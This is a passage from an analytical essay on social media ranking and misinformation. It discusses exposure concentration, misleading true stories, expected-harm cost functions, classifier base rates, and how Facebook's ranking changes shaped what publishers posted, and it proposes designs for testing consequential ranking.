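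In a group of 100 people with 100 exposures to false posts between them, one person would have 80 and the others about 0.2 each. If downranking halved everyone's exposure, that person would see 40 fewer false posts and the others about 0.1 fewer each. Average belief could hardly change, even if false posts were quite persuasive.

This argument is convincing for averages, but it doesn't show that the effect on the most exposed people is small. Budak and colleagues recommend holding platforms responsible for these extreme cases, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest. Downranking may achieve least in these cases, because many heavy consumers look for the material. When YouTube announced its change, it said that borderline videos would still be available in search and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

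The low figures for exposure have their own weaknesses. Most rely on ratings of whole websites, which have the errors described earlier. The figures also come from platforms that were already removing or downranking some misinformation, and mainly from the United States and Western Europe.

Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, measured belief directly. They surveyed Americans five times around the 2020 election and, in a separate study, seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they chose true and false claims from stories that were drawing high engagement, then asked participants how true each claim was. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the average was around 0.75. Tracking software recorded when most participants used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

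Heavier use was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones on any of the four platforms. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both studies, but this relationship disappeared in the tracking data. In earlier surveys, however, one of the researchers had found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans (Garrett, 2019, *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*).

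These surveys measured time on a platform, not exposure to false posts. An extra hour on Facebook brings many accurate or irrelevant posts and perhaps no false ones, so Budak and colleagues' figures would predict a null result. That result provides little evidence about how reading a false post affects someone, or whether downranking it would help.

Experiments provide more direct evidence on that question, but their results are mixed. The Facebook experiment that downranked like-minded sources slightly reduced exposure to misinformation but did not change belief in false claims. Li, Bond and colleagues cite another experiment from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook became modestly less likely to believe three false claims but also knew less about current events. By contrast, the extra news in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not measurably improve what people knew.

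Corrections have a clearer effect when people read them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes an experiment in which people were better at recognising misleading posts when they saw notes beside them. This shows that a note can correct a belief about one post, but not that people remember the correction later.

### True stories that mislead

Low exposure to false posts would matter less if people formed mistaken beliefs from accurate ones. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts (who also worked on the paper by Budak and colleagues) and David Rand estimated how Facebook links affected Americans' willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes the method, which combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning.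 The team measured how headlines changed people's intentions, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and multiplied each predicted effect by the number of people who had seen the link.

According to CIDRAP's report on the study, links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views from January to March 2021, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they lowered vaccination intentions by only 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

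One *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, reached more than 50 million users and had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives a political example from 2020, a popular story about discarded military ballots that were mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline omitted that there were only nine.

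By these estimates, downranking flagged links could have raised vaccination intentions by at most 0.05 points, even if every one had been hidden from the start. Reducing the effect of the unflagged links by just over 2% would have raised them by the same amount.

Facebook was already limiting the reach of misinformation, which may explain some of the 46-fold gap. But even if flagged links would otherwise have had twice as many views, the gap would still be 23-fold. A more serious uncertainty is that the team extrapolated to the whole country from experiments that measured intentions just after people read a headline. Allen calls her estimate that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated "back-of-the-envelope".

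### What should the cost count?

If the penalty in a consequential ranking model counted only flagged posts, it would assign no harm to the *Tribune* article, and none to a false rumour until somebody flagged it. Planning ahead would not fix either problem. Views before the flag would still carry no penalty, so there would be little reason to prevent them except to reduce views afterwards.

A better cost would apply from a post's first view:

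expected harm = expected further views × chance that the post misleads × harm per view if it does

Suppose a false claim that nobody has yet flagged has an 80% chance of misleading people, does 1.5 units of harm per view and will get 100,000 more views. Its expected harm is 120,000 units. A true story with a misleading headline might have a 50% chance of misleading people and do only 0.3 units of harm per view, but get 50 million more views. Its expected harm is 7.5 million units. A platform could send posts to reviewers in order of expected harm, highest first.

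Using the same score to push posts down is harder to justify, because a doctor's unexplained death is news. A platform could instead rank accurate reports of the same story, putting those that explain how rare such deaths are above those that don't. It could also measure harm across the whole feed, because ten reports in a row of deaths after vaccination may give people a false idea of how often they happen, even though a single report informs them.

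### When most demoted posts are accurate

To act early, a platform has to rely on a classifier before any human has checked the post, so it may also demote accurate posts. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 new posts are false, and that the classifier catches 86% of the false posts, the rate Faddoul and colleagues reported for theirs, and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. It flags 860 false posts and 4,950 accurate ones. If the platform demotes every flagged post, 85% of the demoted posts are accurate.

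The problem comes mainly from how rare false posts are:

| False posts among all posts | False posts demoted | Accurate posts demoted | Accurate share of demoted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43,000 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 10% | 8,600 | 4,500 | 34% |
| 1% | 860 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 0.3% | 258 | 4,985 | 95% |

Developers often test classifiers on samples with similar numbers of true and false items. The first row shows such a sample, and the classifier looks excellent on it. Faddoul and colleagues reported that 78% of the videos their classifier flagged were conspiratorial, but they had chosen test videos evenly across the range of classifier scores. That figure would not hold in a feed where conspiratorial videos were rare.

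A stricter threshold demotes fewer accurate posts but misses more false ones. If the classifier caught 40% of false posts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of accurate ones, in the 1% case it would demote 400 false posts and 99 accurate ones, and miss 600 false posts.

The platform can also use the probability that a post is false instead of a yes-or-no flag. Suppose a false post does 1 unit of harm, the trade-off weight λ is 0.5, and a flagged post has a 15% chance of being false. Treating the post as certainly false multiplies its odds of ranking above a harmless post by exp(−1/0.5), or 0.14. Using the 15% probability gives a multiplier of exp(−0.15/0.5), or 0.74. Accurate posts that were flagged then lose much less reach, but so do false posts with the same score.

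Penalties for repeat sharers would make classifier errors more harmful. Facebook's strikes came from human fact-checkers. If a platform used a classifier with the 5% error rate above instead, and its errors were independent, an account that published 20 accurate posts in 90 days would have a 26% chance of at least two wrongful strikes. With 100 accurate posts, the chance would be 96%, so the rule would penalise almost every newsroom that posts that often.

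## Does ranking change what people post as well as what they read?

People seem to adapt their posts to what a ranking rewards, but how much this changes the amount of hostile or false material is much less clear. Most ranking experiments can't detect such a change because they alter a few people's feeds and leave everyone else's posts as they were.

A writer with 10,000 followers would have had roughly one follower in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. If an altered feed made that follower 80% less likely to see an insulting post, the post's audience would shrink by 0.008%, and the writer would have no reason to post differently. If the platform altered everyone's feed this way, the post's audience would shrink by 80%.

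Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on readers' beliefs misses ranking's effect on what people post. On this account, engagement ranking is a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. People who post learn which messages spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could then do serious damage even if short experiments find little persuasion. In the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, Munger goes further and suggests that audiences' feedback to producers is by far the largest effect.

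The argument explains the null results in earlier experiments, but it would also fit almost any other null result, so it needs direct evidence that ranking changes what people post.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passively consumed content such as videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that the company was also worried about falling engagement. Facebook's internal point system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for the relationship between the users. Without the multipliers, a family photo with 400 likes and 5 significant comments would score 550, while a post that started an argument and drew 50 likes and 60 significant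 comments would score 1,850.

That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successful posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

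These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. The Polish figure is a team's estimate of its own behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. Still, the researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India, and the parties were admitting to unflattering behaviour.

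Facebook's data scientists later focused on a term called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the system expected people to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other posts if doing so would materially reduce engagement. Facebook used the forecast of a post's later spread to promote it, whereas a consequential ranking model would use a similar forecast to hold back harmful posts.

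### What audiences pass on

The 2018 change may also have affected what readers chose to share. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, estimates that it increased homophily on Facebook by 117%, where homophily is the tendency of reshared news to reach people with similar rather than different politics. Users became more likely to reshare news from outlets on their own side when they saw it, and less reliable mainstream outlets gained engagement relative to more reliable ones.

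In Shaw's explanation, people who expect a friendly audience can share a doubtful story with less risk of criticism. Nobody's beliefs have to change for this to happen, which would fit the finding that removing reshares left political attitudes unchanged.

For each 1% rise in homophily, Shaw estimates that users' preference for sharing their own side's news rose by 0.44%, but the average divisiveness of shared articles rose by only 0.05%. The estimates depend on a single update, so anything else that altered news sharing in early 2018 could distort them. A study covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* has the same problem. Shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, but the researchers could not be sure why.

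### Newspapers that publish the same story twice

Newspapers offer a better test because they often run the same article online and in print, and Facebook's ranking has no direct influence on the print version. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared American newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines of the same articles. A slant score measured how closely the wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

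Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline went with 0.71 points more difference between the headline and the post. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41 points. The number of posts and their emotional tone did not change. Views per post fell by about 27%, but engagement per view stayed about the same, which suggests that editors were responding to the ranking rather than to a change in readers' tastes.

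This is good evidence that editors had been rewriting headlines for Facebook and then did so less, but it doesn't show that the posts became milder. Posts began to follow their print headlines more closely, so those with strongly slanted print headlines became more slanted relative to other posts. The slant score is also crude. It rates a *New York Times* post about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly slanted and a print headline about "Dismantling the Care Act" as neutral, though many readers would find the second more hostile.

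Shen also estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove roughly 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. That figure comes from a model of how readers, Facebook and newspapers respond to each other, so it is much less certain than the change in headlines. Meta reversed its policy on political content in January 2025, as Giglietto (2026) notes in *Meta's Political Content Reduction Policy and Italian Parliamentarians' Facebook Visibility*. If Shen is right, editors should have started rewriting their headlines again after the reversal, which researchers could test.

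Ranking can also improve what publishers post. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its feed to favour higher-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that the newspapers posted about 30% more substantive political news after the changes. Each newspaper's posts also covered a wider range of political viewpoints. An experiment on individual readers would not have detected this benefit.

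Lower exposure can also drive good writers away. In the theoretical model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), exposure is creators' reward for effort, and whole categories of content can disappear if their creators get too little exposure. A platform that demotes all political posts might therefore lose careful reporting as well as insults.

### How likes teach outrage

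Ordinary users also learn from their audiences. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, then tested whether likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets predicted more outrage in that person's tweets the next day. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets.

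When feedback on outrage doubled, people expressed 2–3% more of it on their next day of tweeting. Brady and colleagues expect this effect to add up over time, especially for people with many followers. But it was weaker among people with a longer history on Twitter, which suggests that they settle into habits instead of expressing ever more outrage.

The Twitter data are observational, but two behavioural experiments with 240 people in total also supported the idea that feedback teaches people to express outrage. In a larger field experiment on Facebook, encouragement from peers increased posting by about 0.7%, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). None of these studies tested ranking. Ranking affects how many people can like a post, but the audience still decides whether to like it.

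People also copy what seems normal. In the Twitter study, users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage regardless of their own politics, and likes had less effect on how much they expressed. Brady, Luo and colleagues later found that readers judge writers to be more outraged than the writers say they are, so people may be copying more outrage than others actually feel.

A browser extension could test this kind of copying, because it changes what participants read. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments written by their participants, which could show whether people with calmer feeds write more calmly. The extension could not test the effect of rewards, because followers would still see and like participants' outraged posts.

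A simple downranking rule may be better at changing what people post, because writers can learn to avoid hostility if hostile posts always lose reach. A planner might demote an insult from a large account but leave the same words from a small account alone. This prevents more spread but makes it harder for writers to learn what to avoid. The simulation by Tabibian and colleagues did not include this learning, since new posts were equally likely to be risky whatever the ranking had rewarded before.

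### Measuring slower and wider effects

Readers take a long time to adjust. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which changes to the quality of advertisements, or to the variety of YouTube's recommendations, altered users' behaviour over several months. It estimates that a recommender's influence on a user can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Writers may take longer than readers, because they have to notice what works before they can change.

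Long holdout groups keep a random set of users on an old ranking while everyone else gets newer ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of why duration matters. Facebook users with a partly chronological feed spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their time on the site was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, which used a similar feed, the average fall over three months was 20%. But holdouts measure only effects on readers, because people in the holdout group still read posts by writers who have adapted to the main ranking.

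Randomising ranking by community can show how it affects what people post. A platform could give everyone in a forum, town or language group the same ranking, so that most of a writer's audience has the altered feed. This works best where few posts cross between communities.

The drawback is the sample size. Detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found, takes about 21,500 people in each group if the researchers randomise individuals and compare the groups in a single survey. People in the same community resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

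1 + (people surveyed per community − 1) × correlation within communities

With 1,000 people per community and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, and each group needs 236 communities. If the supply of posts changed enough to double the effect, 59 communities per group would be enough.

**Surrogates** are quick measures that stand in for slow ones, as when Pinterest used saves to predict return visits. A surrogate works only if the new ranking doesn't change its relationship with the slow outcome. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, it treated comments as a sign of meaningful interaction. The change slowed the decline in comments, but in surveys that summer many users said their feeds had got worse. Once publishers learned to provoke comments, comments became a less reliable sign of meaningful interaction.

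### Why old logs become unreliable

A platform might hope to avoid a long experiment by estimating what a new ranking would have done from records of the old one. The usual method extends the weights that YouTube's recommender used for single recommendations to whole trajectories:

weight = product over all steps of (new model's probability of the ranking ÷ old model's probability)

Suppose the old model puts a harmless post above a rumour half the time, and the new one would do so 80% of the time. Each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.6 if the harmless post is on top and by 0.4 if the rumour is. Over 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million has the harmless post on top every time. That trajectory counts as much as 12,000 ordinary ones, so what happened to its users would dominate the estimate.

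One measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which is the number of trajectories divided by the average squared weight. The table starts with a million recorded trajectories.

| Steps in each trajectory | New model favours the harmless post 60% of the time | New model favours it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962,000 | 735,000 |
| 10 | 676,000 | 46,000 |
| 20 | 456,000 | 2,100 |
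| 50 | 141,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 20,000 | fewer than 1 |

Even a change from 50% to 51% would reduce a million trajectories to about 18,000 over 10,000 steps, and to effectively none over 100,000. Engineers can cap the weights or correct for only a few steps, but the estimate then leaves out some of the long-term effects that planning is supposed to capture. A platform's logs also contain only posts that people wrote under the old ranking, no matter how many logs it has.

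Building a model of users instead brings a different problem, because a platform cannot observe a person's satisfaction or tastes directly. Mladenov and colleagues give a limit on the resulting error in estimated long-term value:

2 × ε × r ÷ (1 − γ)³

Here ε is the error in predicting the user's next state, r is the largest reward at one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so looking ten times further ahead makes the limit on the resulting error 1,000 times larger. With an ε of 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, the resulting error could be up to 20% of the highest possible total reward. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is 20 times that total, so it provides no useful guarantee. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a platform could not assume that they are.

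Mladenov and colleagues suggest keeping the same choice for many steps, so that its effect grows large enough to distinguish from noise. This suits tastes that change over months but is too slow for a rumour that finishes spreading within a day.

### What a direct test of consequential ranking would need

A field test of planning would compare three feeds:

- the original feed;
- a one-step re-ranker;
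- a planner with the same cost function and the same candidate posts.

The two altered feeds have to lose the same amount of engagement, which could be 1% each in a pilot. Engagement may drift as people adjust, so it would be safer to run each feed at several strengths and compare harm at matching levels of engagement over the whole period. The engineers should also tune the one-step rule's weights as carefully as the planner's, which Tabibian and colleagues did not do.

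Randomising individuals would underestimate the planner's advantage, because if the planner stopped a rumour early, people in the other groups would see less of it too. Reddit's forums would suit an experiment that randomised communities instead, and users in live threads could react to the new order, unlike those in the replayed threads. On a platform such as X, existing users would still follow accounts they had found under the old algorithm, so researchers should report results for new users separately.

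Polarisation would be a poor main outcome. If the one-step rule reduced it by 0.027 standard deviations and planning reduced it by a further quarter of that amount, detecting the difference would take about 344,000 people in each group, before allowing for the clustering of people in communities. Views of harmful posts would be a more practical outcome, because the platform records them for everyone. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of posts without knowing which feed had shown them, so that neither ranker could score better by exploiting errors in the cost function.

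The test should last at least three months so that readers have time to adjust, and preferably a year so that writers do too. Researchers should compare the posts people write in each community as well as the posts they see, and check whether either ranker reduced harm by driving particular groups away. A fourth feed could add a simple forecast of each post's spread to the one-step score. If it performed as well as the planner, platforms would have little reason to build anything more complicated.
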